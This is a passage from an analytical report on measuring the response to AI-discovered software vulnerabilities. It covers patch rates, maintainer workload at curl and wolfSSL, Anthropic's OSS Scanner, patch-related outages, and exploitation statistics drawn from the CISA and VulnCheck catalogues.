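| Big Sleep | Oct 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Feb 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outsiders** | | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Nov 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | Nov 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Nov 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
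| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects, and syzbot does similar work on the Linux kernel. Project Zero is Google's team of human researchers. Patch the Planet is a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits, and XBOW is a company whose AI agent reported flaws through the bounty platform HackerOne. The figures here for OSS-Fuzz, syzbot and Project Zero predate discovery by language models, so bulk reports already had a low patch rate before AI produced them.

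Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of curated reports, which people selected and sent in small numbers, but only 5 to 26% of bulk reports. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to the reporting route alone, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of what they report.

Differences in the reports' age alone could produce a large gap in patch rates. Project Zero's oldest reports in the table had three years to be fixed, while many of Anthropic's were a few weeks old. Only OSS-Fuzz (71%) and syzbot (26%) use a fixed 90-day window, so the comparison between them is the most trustworthy in the table, although OSS-Fuzz covers hundreds of projects and syzbot covers a single, very large one.

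Severity probably matters a great deal for Anthropic's two rows. The outside firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 reviewed findings in the dashboard's severity comparison (76%) as high or critical. The model gave those ratings to only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports sent by May (16%). Maintainers with limited time will fix the serious ones first. Direct reports can also include false alarms, which maintainers won't fix.

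The categories are also debatable, because the outside firms' review of Anthropic's findings seems a lot like curation. Moving the reviewed findings to the curated group would widen that group's range to 25–94%, and the two groups would no longer be clearly separated.

Organizations seem to fix flaws fastest in their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of relying on volunteers. Anthropic did not report how many vulnerabilities the customers found, so there is no patch rate to compare with others.

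A large finder could run an experiment to test whether the route itself matters. It would take a few hundred confirmed flaws of similar severity and randomly choose half to send to maintainers in small batches with a proposed patch. The rest would be sent in the usual way. After 90 days, the difference in patch rates would be the effect of the route. With 200 reports in each half, a rise from 25% to 40% would be easy to detect.

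### From the fix to the user

Organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Lbath and colleagues cite. This is the newest broad figure on patch installation. Attackers were already using these flaws, so organisations were under more pressure to install these fixes than most others.

The 26% has the same weakness as a raw patch rate, because an organisation that learned of a flaw in December had little time to deal with it before the year ended. Full remediation is also a demanding standard. A company that has updated 990 of its 1,000 machines does not meet it, though it is much safer than one that has updated none. A regulator would learn more from the share of machines updated within 7, 30 and 90 days of a fix's release.

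Automatic updates help, but perhaps less than expected. In an older study cited by Lbath and colleagues, silent updates, which install without asking the user, took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, while manual updates took 41. If attackers start to use a flaw within a week, most machines would still be unpatched with either method.

When the maintainers of an open-source library release a fix, each product that contains the library needs its own update before its users are safe. Some tools propose these updates automatically. In another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of such security updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build, meaning the project's code no longer compiled or passed its checks. Anthropic's work is mostly on open-source software, so its 629 fixes may not yet have reached many of the people they are meant to protect.

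The people who install fixes now have far more work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos. By November, Microsoft's monthly figure was more than 1,200, nearly 20 times that of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes together, so administrators don't have to install 1,200 separate updates, but each bundle now changes more of the system and requires more testing.

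### Fixes that fail

A fix can fail by leaving part of the flaw in place or by breaking something else. Patch rates count both as successes.

Incomplete fixes were a problem long before AI. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. At that rate, about 44 of the 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard would be incomplete. An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one because it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

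AI systems can also write fixes, which need the same scrutiny. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gave three AI systems 209 known memory flaws to repair. The systems produced a patch that built correctly and stopped the known attack in 57 to 85% of cases. A separate experiment tested software in which a change had already stopped the first attack, and a different attack still worked in 92 of 524 tests (18%). This shows that stopping the demonstrated attack is not enough to count a flaw as fixed. The 18% is not a failure rate for released patches, because some tests involved unfinished repairs and the tests were not independent of one another.

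OpenAI reports a much better result for its Defense Factory, which writes and checks fixes for partner organisations. According to Lbath and colleagues, 0.53% of the fixes were rolled back, or removed after installation. This figure comes from the developer and mostly captures fixes that broke something noticeable. It misses patches that run smoothly but leave the flaw open. A regulator could catch those by having reviewers attack a random sample of fixed flaws again, using variations on the original attack.

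### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November, a series of failures raised the possibility that hurried patching was breaking important systems. *Patch Me If You Can*, a commentator's newsletter (Kuo, 2026), lists the main ones. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November for users in more than 70 countries. On Friday, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts on Monday, and on Tuesday Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

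Banks and the NSA reportedly linked the US outages to rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". Experts told The Straits Times that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

According to Kuo, the organisations themselves gave more ordinary explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release. These could be consistent with what the officials said, since a software release may well contain security fixes and a company may replace a router's software because of a flaw. But large systems also fail in weeks without unusual patching, and people who expect patches to cause outages will tend to blame patches for any outage. Hurried fixes probably caused some of the November failures,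 but it is unclear how many, and "AI caused the outages" would be a poor summary even of those. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams rushing to fix the flaws that AI uncovers, with some of their patches causing system failures.

More fixes would cause more failures even if patches had become no worse. Suppose that 0.53% of fixes cause trouble, which is the Defense Factory's rollback rate, used here only as an illustration. A month with 60 fixes would then produce a problem about once every three months, while a month with 1,200 would produce about six problems. Failures would rise further if administrators rushed and cut their testing short, a danger that former security officials warned of in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

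This makes it risky for a regulator to set a target for time to fix alone. A vendor can release fixes sooner by testing them less, and an organisation can install them sooner in the same way. Publishing the speed figures together with the share of security updates that users had to roll back would make that shortcut visible. Operators of critical systems could also record, for each major outage, which change triggered it, whether the change included a security fix, and how long they had tested it.

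## Reading how vendors and maintainers respond

By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had received 5,087 findings from Anthropic, and 4,458 of these had no fix that Anthropic knew of. A patch rate counts all 4,458 as unpatched, whatever the reason. Some maintainers may never have opened the report, while others may have read it and disagreed, or decided that the bug was real but harmless. Someone else may have already reported some of the flaws. Some reports are waiting behind more urgent work, and a few flaws were probably fixed weeks ago without an announcement. A regulator would respond differently to each situation, so it needs measures that distinguish them.

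### Measures that separate the reasons

| Why there is no known fix | Measure | Can outsiders calculate it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has read the report | Share of reports with a reply, and time to first reply | The share for Anthropic's reports, but the time only for projects that handle reports in public |
| The maintainer disputes it or considers it harmless | Share rejected, by reason | For curl, but not for Anthropic's reports as a whole |
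| Somebody had already reported it | Share of duplicates | Only for repeats among Anthropic's own findings |
| It is waiting in a queue | Open reports per maintainer | Only for projects that handle reports in public |
| The maintainer fixed it silently | Share of fixes without an advisory | For May 2026, but not for November |

The accepted, rejected and duplicate shares should cover only reports with a verdict, with pending reports listed separately. A median time to first reply that covers only answered reports leaves out the slowest cases, as happens with time to fix. The survival method from the previous section works here too, with the first reply as the measured event instead of the fix. Automatic confirmations shouldn't count as replies.

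Backlog per maintainer is easier to interpret as the number of weeks needed to clear it. If three maintainers have 60 open reports and together close five a week, they need 12 weeks to clear the backlog, assuming nothing new arrives. If eight new reports arrive each week, the backlog grows by three a week.

The share of silent fixes was at least 9% in May, when nine of the 97 fixes Anthropic knew of had neither an advisory nor a CVE record. We can't calculate a newer share from Anthropic's November totals of 733 identifiers and 629 fixes, because a finding can have two identifiers and some findings have an identifier before they have a fix.

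A regulator would also want the share of flaws still unfixed at the disclosure deadline. The Zero Day Initiative's dates show how many of its published flaws took longer than 120 days, which allows a partial calculation. Anthropic's ledger doesn't show the dates of most open reports, so outsiders can't do the same for its findings.

### Fewer reports get a reply

In May, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they had received (91%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By November they had acknowledged 3,635 of 5,087 (71%), and the number of unanswered reports had grown from 145 to 1,452.

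New reports are less likely to have a reply, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because most of the May reports were also less than six weeks old. A shift towards reports that no outside firm had checked doesn't explain it either, since these made up 71% of the total in May and 63% in November. Probably either maintainers have become slower to reply or Anthropic has moved on to projects that reply less often. A breakdown of the replies by project or month would show which, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't give one.

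Maintainers had still replied to most of the reports that lacked a fix. Even if all 1,452 unanswered reports were unfixed, maintainers had replied to the other 3,006 unfixed reports, or 67% of the unfixed total. Anthropic counts any response from the maintainer as an acknowledgement, so these replies could range from a brief thank-you to a detailed rejection. The totals don't show how many maintainers accepted the finding.

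### Curl: 11% vulnerabilities, 91% real problems

Curl, the data-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg maintains, is a much more detailed example. At the end of October, one of its maintainers signed the project up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email arrived on 5 November with 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 Medium severity and the other 44 Low.

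Stenberg spread their publication over several days to soften the impact on the team. VulnCheck took its figures for an article of 9 November partway through:

| | VulnCheck's article, 9 November | Stenberg's later tally |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 34 | 45 |
| Confirmed, low severity | 6 | 5 |
| Rejected as vulnerabilities | 19 | 40 |
| Pending | 9 | 0 |

In the early figures, maintainers had confirmed 18% of the published reports, or 24% of those with a verdict. The final figure was 11%. The number of confirmed flaws fell by one, perhaps because the maintainers changed a verdict or VulnCheck included someone else's report. A regulator should wait for a complete batch before publishing an acceptance rate.

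"Rejected" is also misleading here. Of the 40 rejected reports, 36 described real bugs that curl's maintainers did not consider security problems. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Anthropic's true positive rate includes "won't fix" bugs, even those outside what a project tries to protect against. VulnCheck argues that curl's verdicts cast doubt on this rate. If curl's 36 ordinary bugs count as true positives, though, 41 of the 45 reports were right, or 91%, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The outside firms did not review these 45 reports, so the comparison can't confirm Anthropic's rate, but the difference in definitions alone could explain most of the gap between that rate and curl's verdicts. VulnCheck's criticism does apply to anyone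 who reads "true positive" as "vulnerability", because 36 of the 41 correct reports (88%) described ordinary bugs.

An acceptance rate can also hide a large change in quality. In mid-2025, Stenberg said that about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be real vulnerabilities. Many of the rest were worthless. In May 2025, he wrote that curl had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). The project required reporters to state whether they had used AI and banned anyone who submitted what it judged to be "AI slop".

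The scanner's 11% is not much higher than 5%, but most of its reports led to an improvement in curl. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, although all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent. He now complains that there are too many reports, that they are far too long, and that they call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's.

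Part of that difference comes from curl, which has gradually raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Many reports depend on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and Stenberg sees little point in issuing security notices for these. The project can't dismiss every minor flaw, because the CVE system has an appeals process and another issuer could then assign the identifier. The project could measure how much of the fall in acceptance comes from the stricter standard by applying it to a sample of reports from early 2026.

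One batch is also a poor basis for judging a model or a service. In May, the Mythos scan of curl found just one vulnerability, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. By contrast, 11 of the real problems in the November batch were still open when Stenberg wrote his summary. The team seems to have prioritised sensibly, which a patch rate that ignored severity would not show.

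### wolfSSL's different policy

Mythos Preview also found flaws in the encryption library wolfSSL, whose developers responded much more enthusiastically. Their post "wolfSSL" credits the model with eight CVE records and with prompting the release of version 5.9.1. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, none of which had found these flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists 13 public CVE records for wolfSSL, six of them rated High or Critical.

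In a post for worried users, wolfSSL (2026) explains that the number of CVE records per release rose from eight in version 5.8.4 to 15 in 5.9.0 and 22 in 5.9.1. The company decided to keep disclosing flaws promptly, however many a release has. Curl has responded to the same pressure by accepting fewer minor flaws. Given identical reports, wolfSSL might well accept more than curl, so their acceptance rates can't be used to rank the models that found the flaws.

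wolfSSL also reports that it kept to its historical average of about 36 hours from report to fix during a month of heavy AI-assisted reporting. It attributes its relatively low number of outside reports to years of scanning its own code with AI tools. The average probably leaves out reports that are still open, and it comes from a company that sells security software. Even so, it is strong evidence that a large number of AI-assisted reports doesn't always slow a project down. However, wolfSSL has paid staff and its own scanners, which most volunteer projects lack.

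### The dispute over OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October because it could not check its findings fast enough. Anthropic's information page for the service, *OSS Scanner*, describes an optional fast track that sends projects the model's reports without human review. Enrolled projects get an initial scan and then periodic ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, adds that maintainers can specify what to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave.

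Cornelißen (2026), writing in *OSS Scanner*, objects that Anthropic is solving its own problem. Whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have, since they now do the checking. VulnCheck makes the same complaint and cites curl's results as evidence.

The checking work has moved to maintainers, but projects have to ask for the reports, which weakens the complaint. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Stenberg points out that if curl hadn't enrolled, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. The complaint is stronger for the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November without an outside check. Some maintainers had requested unchecked reports, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many.

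How much work the scanner creates depends on the quality of its reports. Pogorelec writes that security testers assessed 97 findings rated High or Critical, which an early version had produced across 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This is an excellent result for serious findings, but it has little bearing on curl's batch, which contained no serious findings.

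Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Pogorelec that AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. A working exploit helps most, because an engineer can verify the problem at once. OpenSSL and curl seem to disagree mainly about how much minor findings are worth, so the scanner might cause less friction if projects could set a minimum severity for reported findings.

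### Requests to slow down, new rules and credits

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as acknowledging in May that Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". A finder that discloses more slowly will show a better patch rate, because fewer of its reports are recent, but the unreported flaws remain in the software. Any response figure should therefore appear next to the number of confirmed flaws the finder is holding back.

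Anthropic is only one source of the reports that maintainers have to handle. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described maintainers' inboxes filling with AI-written reports that lacked specific details or didn't identify real errors. Curl's experience suggests that quality has improved since then, but good reports take more work than bad ones because somebody has to fix the bug. Stenberg describes all of curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded. He thanks eight other core maintainers by name, and Anthropic's email of 5 November alone contained about five suspected vulnerabilities for each of the nine. Publishing a fix also creates new work, because researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix.

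The Atlantic Council reports that bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, are also struggling to keep pace with the volume of findings, and that rewards for outside researchers are lagging behind. When a programme changes what it pays for or accepts, the number of reports and the acceptance rate can shift even if the software and the models stay the same, so a regulator should record the date of every such change.

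Curl's new rules show how large the effect could be. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws publicly on GitHub, and only High and Critical ones privately on HackerOne, a platform for receiving security reports. If somebody submits a Low or Medium flaw to HackerOne, curl closes the report as "informative" and asks for a new one on GitHub. Anyone who measured curl's response from HackerOne alone would see a surge of apparent rejections, including some real vulnerabilities that had moved to GitHub.

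The change also makes curl unusually easy to study. Each public report gets one label while the maintainers assess it and another for the verdict. From the labels and their dates, an outsider can calculate the time to first reply, the time to a verdict, the share accepted and the number still open. Stenberg admits that the change also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before users receive the fix.

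To help maintainers, AI companies have mostly offered access to their models. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Grants will support patching, automated scanning that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. TNW objects that "credits are not maintainers", because a project still needs people to use the credits. A project with a team could benefit a great deal, but one with a single exhausted volunteer might not have time to apply.

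### When vendors search their own code

None of these response measures work well when a company finds flaws in its own products, because there is no outside report to answer or reject. Microsoft's 622 fixes in July 2026 were a record at the time, but the company has not published how many flaws its staff and tools had found or how long those flaws had gone unfixed. Google has not published these figures either for the 401 Chrome vulnerabilities in July that it reported itself. Mozilla has been more open, linking 271 fixes in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview, but that figure does not show how many flaws the model found.

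When a vendor searches its own code, the people who find a flaw can talk directly to those who fix it, and they know which features customers use. They can also catch flaws before release. wolfSSL has two AI tools, Fenrir and Skoll, that regularly check unreleased code. If this becomes common, the number of published vulnerabilities could fall because fewer flaws reach users. It could also fall because vendors stop publishing vulnerabilities, and a CVE count doesn't show which is the cause.

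wolfSSL calls it a legitimate concern that large organisations will fix flaws silently. For open-source products, a regulator could check this by having experts examine a random sample of code changes and count the security fixes that have no advisory. In 1,000 changes, for example, they might find 40 security fixes, 30 with an advisory and 10 without. The estimated silent share would be 25%. Products whose code is secret would require the vendor's cooperation. The vendor could report the number of serious flaws it found, fixed and published each quarter, and an auditor could compare a sample of the figures with its internal records.

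New reports may also be slowing. wolfSSL saw signs in spring that new discoveries in its code were tapering off, and Hendrix and Faler list a November article in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked. Stenberg, however, expects no decrease for several months. A vendor's internal count of new findings per hour of scanning would be better evidence than these impressions, because it would fall as flaws became harder to find.

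### AI agents in published fixes

AI may also reduce the backlog by writing fixes, although Lbath and colleagues found that fixing flaws is the least measured of the tasks these systems perform. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI coding agents in the public history of security fixes. The study collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and searched the linked projects for four kinds of evidence: known agent accounts, credits to agents in the descriptions of code changes, agent instruction files, and agent configuration files.

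The search matched 498 advisories. The researchers removed 29 that had matched a person's name instead of a tool's, leaving 469 from 189 projects. In 448 of these, an account or a credit directly linked an agent to a code change that the advisory cites. The other 21 had only instruction or configuration files, which show that a project uses agents but not that one wrote the fix. Claude was the most common tool, followed by Copilot and Cursor. More than half of the advisories were rated High (200) or Critical (49).

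These advisories make up about 3.5% of the study's comparison set for the same months. The true share is probably higher, because developers can use an agent without leaving any trace. A credit also doesn't show how much of the fix the agent wrote.

Segal and colleagues then measured the time from an advisory's first publication to GitHub's review, after which GitHub can use the advisory to alert affected projects. The average was 22.0 days for advisories with signs of AI and 19.5 days for others from the same months. After they adjusted for how the advisories reached GitHub, the remaining difference of 2.5 days could be due to chance.

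Advisories with signs of AI took 13 days less to review than advisories from July 2022 to August 2025, which averaged 35.2 days. This difference isn't evidence that agents speed up review, because all advisories now move through review faster and more of them take the quicker route. More importantly, the study measures time only from when an advisory becomes public, so it can't show whether agents help maintainers fix flaws sooner.

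Curl's experience suggests the time savings are still modest. Some of the patches in the scanner's reports were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix. A project could measure the benefit by recording the hours spent on each fix, including review, and whether the maintainers used an AI patch unchanged, edited it or discarded it.

### Poor reports or too little labour?

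The evidence suggests that Anthropic's patch rate is low more because maintainers lack time than because its reports aren't worth acting on, at least for the reports that outside firms had reviewed. The firms had confirmed those flaws and rated about three quarters of them as serious, yet maintainers had fixed only a quarter by November. False alarms can't explain much of that gap, although some of the reports were recent and some maintainers may disagree with the firms about severity, as curl's did with Anthropic. Both explanations are plausible for the unreviewed reports.

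A regulator could find out by drawing a random sample of 200 unfixed reports that are at least 90 days old. Independent engineers would judge whether each flaw is real, whether it matters to users and how many hours a fix would take. The maintainers would explain the delay. If 150 of the flaws were worth fixing, labour would be the main problem. A funder could also offer paid engineering time to a randomly chosen half of a group of projects and model credits to the other half. Comparing the number of fixes in each half after six months would directly test TNW's objection to credits.

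**Small projects.** The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each, but this average doesn't show how many went to projects with only one maintainer. Anthropic could publish reply and patch rates by number of active maintainers without naming any projects. OSS Scanner won't fill this gap, because it mainly accepts established projects with many users and is meant for those that already keep up. If more of Anthropic's reports go to enrolled projects, its overall reply rate could rise even as small projects fall further behind.

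**Deadlines.** To tell whether deadlines are still being met as reports increase, a regulator needs four dates for each report: when the vendor received it, when the deadline expires after any extension, when a fix came out and when the details became public. The share past its deadline should include flaws that are still open. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner have no mandatory 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding. A regulator should report those findings separately, because moving reports into the scanner would improve the share that meets its deadline even if fixes came no faster.

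A vendor can also meet its deadline and still be too slow. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes a period of secrecy less useful. If he is right, projects need to release fixes faster, even while their maintainers are asking finders to slow down. The time between the first public clue, such as a visible code change, and the release that contains the fix would show how long users are exposed to such attacks.

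## Checking whether the flaws are used in attacks

Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, an order telling US federal agencies which flaws to fix first, cites a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used under 4% of public flaws. A new model could therefore find thousands of flaws that get CVE records and hardly change the number of attacks, or it could find a few dozen that are very useful to attackers. The catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited are the main public evidence for telling these cases apart.

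### How a flaw gets into a catalogue

According to SecurityWeek, CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and users can do something about it, such as install a patch. SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations* reports that CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence, which comes from researchers, vendors, partners and threat intelligence services that CISA pays for.

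Gregory (2024) explains that CISA counts an attempted attack even if it fails, including when the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers. But CISA leaves a flaw off its list if there is no fix or workaround, however many people are attacking it.

VulnCheck's catalogue is much larger than CISA's. Garrity counted 495 flaws in it with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Seventy-nine sources were the first to report at least one of them. CISA was first for only 19, while Patchstack, a firm that registers flaws in WordPress plugins, was first for 70. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, from another security firm, gives 239 flaws for its own catalogue and 82 for CISA's over the same six months. A regulator who switched from CISA's catalogue to VulnCheck's would see a sixfold increase in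 exploited flaws that was unrelated to AI.

The catalogues also don't measure damage. The Ghost flaw, which attackers used to compromise more than 700 sites, is a single entry in VulnCheck's catalogue, and a flaw that somebody tried once against a decoy could also be a single entry.

### Why a missing entry is weak evidence

Many attacks go undetected or unlisted. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Decoys are also better at detecting attackers who scan the whole internet than spies who choose their targets. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that espionage groups deliberately attack routers and similar devices, which typically lack the monitoring software that would reveal an attack.

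Evidence can also arrive very late. Garrity gives the time from the CVE record to the first evidence of an attack for every flaw that VulnCheck added:

| First evidence of attack | Added in 2025 | Added in January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
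| Total | 884 | 495 |

In 2026, 61% of the flaws with evidence of attacks had been public for more than a month before that evidence appeared. If AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, checking them a month after publication would miss more than half of those that attackers eventually use.

Most AI-found flaws are recent discoveries. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that no major bug-hunting programme ran for the whole first half of 2026. Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak appeared in May. Some of the flaws they found had been public for only a few weeks when Garrity checked for attacks.

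### 14 of 1,061, and 2 of 442

Garrity checked the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. These included flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel, ActiveMQ, Ghost and BeyondTrust's remote access software. Attackers had used about 1.4% of all flaws, and Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited than others.

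VulnCheck reported in November that attackers had used 2 of the 442 flaws (0.45%) in the narrower group credited to Anthropic. The two were the Ghost flaw and CVE-2026-61500. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

With so few attacked flaws, chance has a large effect on both percentages. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The simplest textbook formula doesn't work for counts this small, because for 2 of 442 it gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of flaws and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

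(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

- 14 of 1,061: (1.32% + 0.18% ± 0.71%) ÷ 1.0036, or about 0.8% to 2.2%
- 2 of 442: (0.45% + 0.43% ± 0.76%) ÷ 1.0087, or about 0.1% to 1.6%

Both intervals include 1.4%, so neither figure shows that AI-found flaws are safer or more dangerous than others. However, 1.4% is near the top of the Anthropic interval. At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442 flaws, and there would be only about a 5% chance of their using two or fewer. But VulnCheck had attributed just 40 records to Anthropic and its partners by mid-April, so most of the 442 had probably been public for less than seven months, which could easily explain a low count.

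The larger sample is big enough to detect a doubling of the rate but not a smaller change. A study would need about 2,500 AI-found flaws to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.1% from 1.4%.

The 1.4% also compares two largely different sets of flaws. It divides the number first exploited in the half-year, whatever their age, by the number of records published in that half-year. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025, only 47.7% had 2025 identifiers (VulnCheck, 2026). The AI figure doesn't have this problem, because all 14 attacked flaws are among the 1,061.

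Garrity's data allow a rough correction to the 1.4% benchmark. That share implies about 35,000 records for the half-year. Attackers could have used at most 347 of them (1.0%) by the end of June, because the other 148 flaws in the table were already more than a year old. Garrity also found that attackers used roughly 200 of the new flaws within 31 days of publication, so the minimum is about 0.6%. The AI group's 1.3% therefore looks slightly high against the fairer benchmark of 0.6% to 1.0%, and its interval excludes the lowest values in that range.

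This is still not good evidence that AI-found flaws attract more attacks. People who use AI may concentrate on important software, and people are more likely to explain how they found a flaw if it makes the news. Some of the 1,061 flaws may also date from before 2026, giving attackers more time to use them. A fair test would compare AI-credited flaws with others of similar severity from the same issuers and months. It would exclude flaws already under attack when they became public, since investigators find some of these by studying the attacks.

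### Are attacks coming sooner?

Time to attack is the number of days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack. Published figures for 2025 and 2026 range from minus seven days to 120 days, mostly because the sources use different start points, end points and samples.

The negative figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The time is counted from the patch's release, so a negative number means that attacks began before the patch on average. Mandiant (2026) says the report's metrics come from its investigations of targeted attacks. Zero-days are probably more common in those than in attacks generally.

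Lbath and colleagues found no such acceleration. They measured the time from a CVE record to CISA's listing for flaws listed within 90 days. The median was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* also uses CISA's catalogue but reports that the median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days.

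| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2–5 days every year since 2022 |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | CISA listing | Median down from 8.5 to 5 days |
| Garrity | CVE record | First evidence of attack, at any age | Median down from 120 to 80 days |

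The time from patch to first attack can have a negative mean and a positive median for the same set of flaws. Suppose attackers first use five flaws −60, 1, 3, 5 and 16 days after the patch. The mean is −7 days and the median is 3. The one zero-day, exploited 60 days before its patch, makes the mean negative even though the other four flaws were first attacked after theirs. Adding a sixth flaw, first attacked 1,000 days after its patch, would raise the mean to 161 days but the median only to 4.

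The Ghost flaw shows how much the measured time to attack depends on the dates used. XLab first saw an attack 80 days after the fix and 76 days after the CVE record. CISA had still not listed the flaw in September, so it would not appear in a median based on CISA's catalogue. The 90-day limit also excludes slower cases by design, so the result of Lbath and colleagues is useful for comparing years but not for estimating how long users typically have before attacks begin. A listing date shows only that attacks had begun by then. If attacks started a week sooner but evidence reached CISA no earlier, the median might hardly change.

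Garrity's median fell from 120 to 80 days mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the new entries. The share of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38% of those added in 2025 to 39% of those added in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck added 75 flaws in six months that attackers had first used 1 to 31 days after publication, almost as many as the 80 it added in all of 2025. Earlier publication of CVE records could explain part of this increase, because if an issuer publishes sooner, an attack that would have come just before the record comes just after it. But the number of flaws attacked on or before publication day fell much less than the number attacked in the following month rose. Attackers probably got faster at using newly published flaws, though six months of data from one catalogue isn't enough to be sure.

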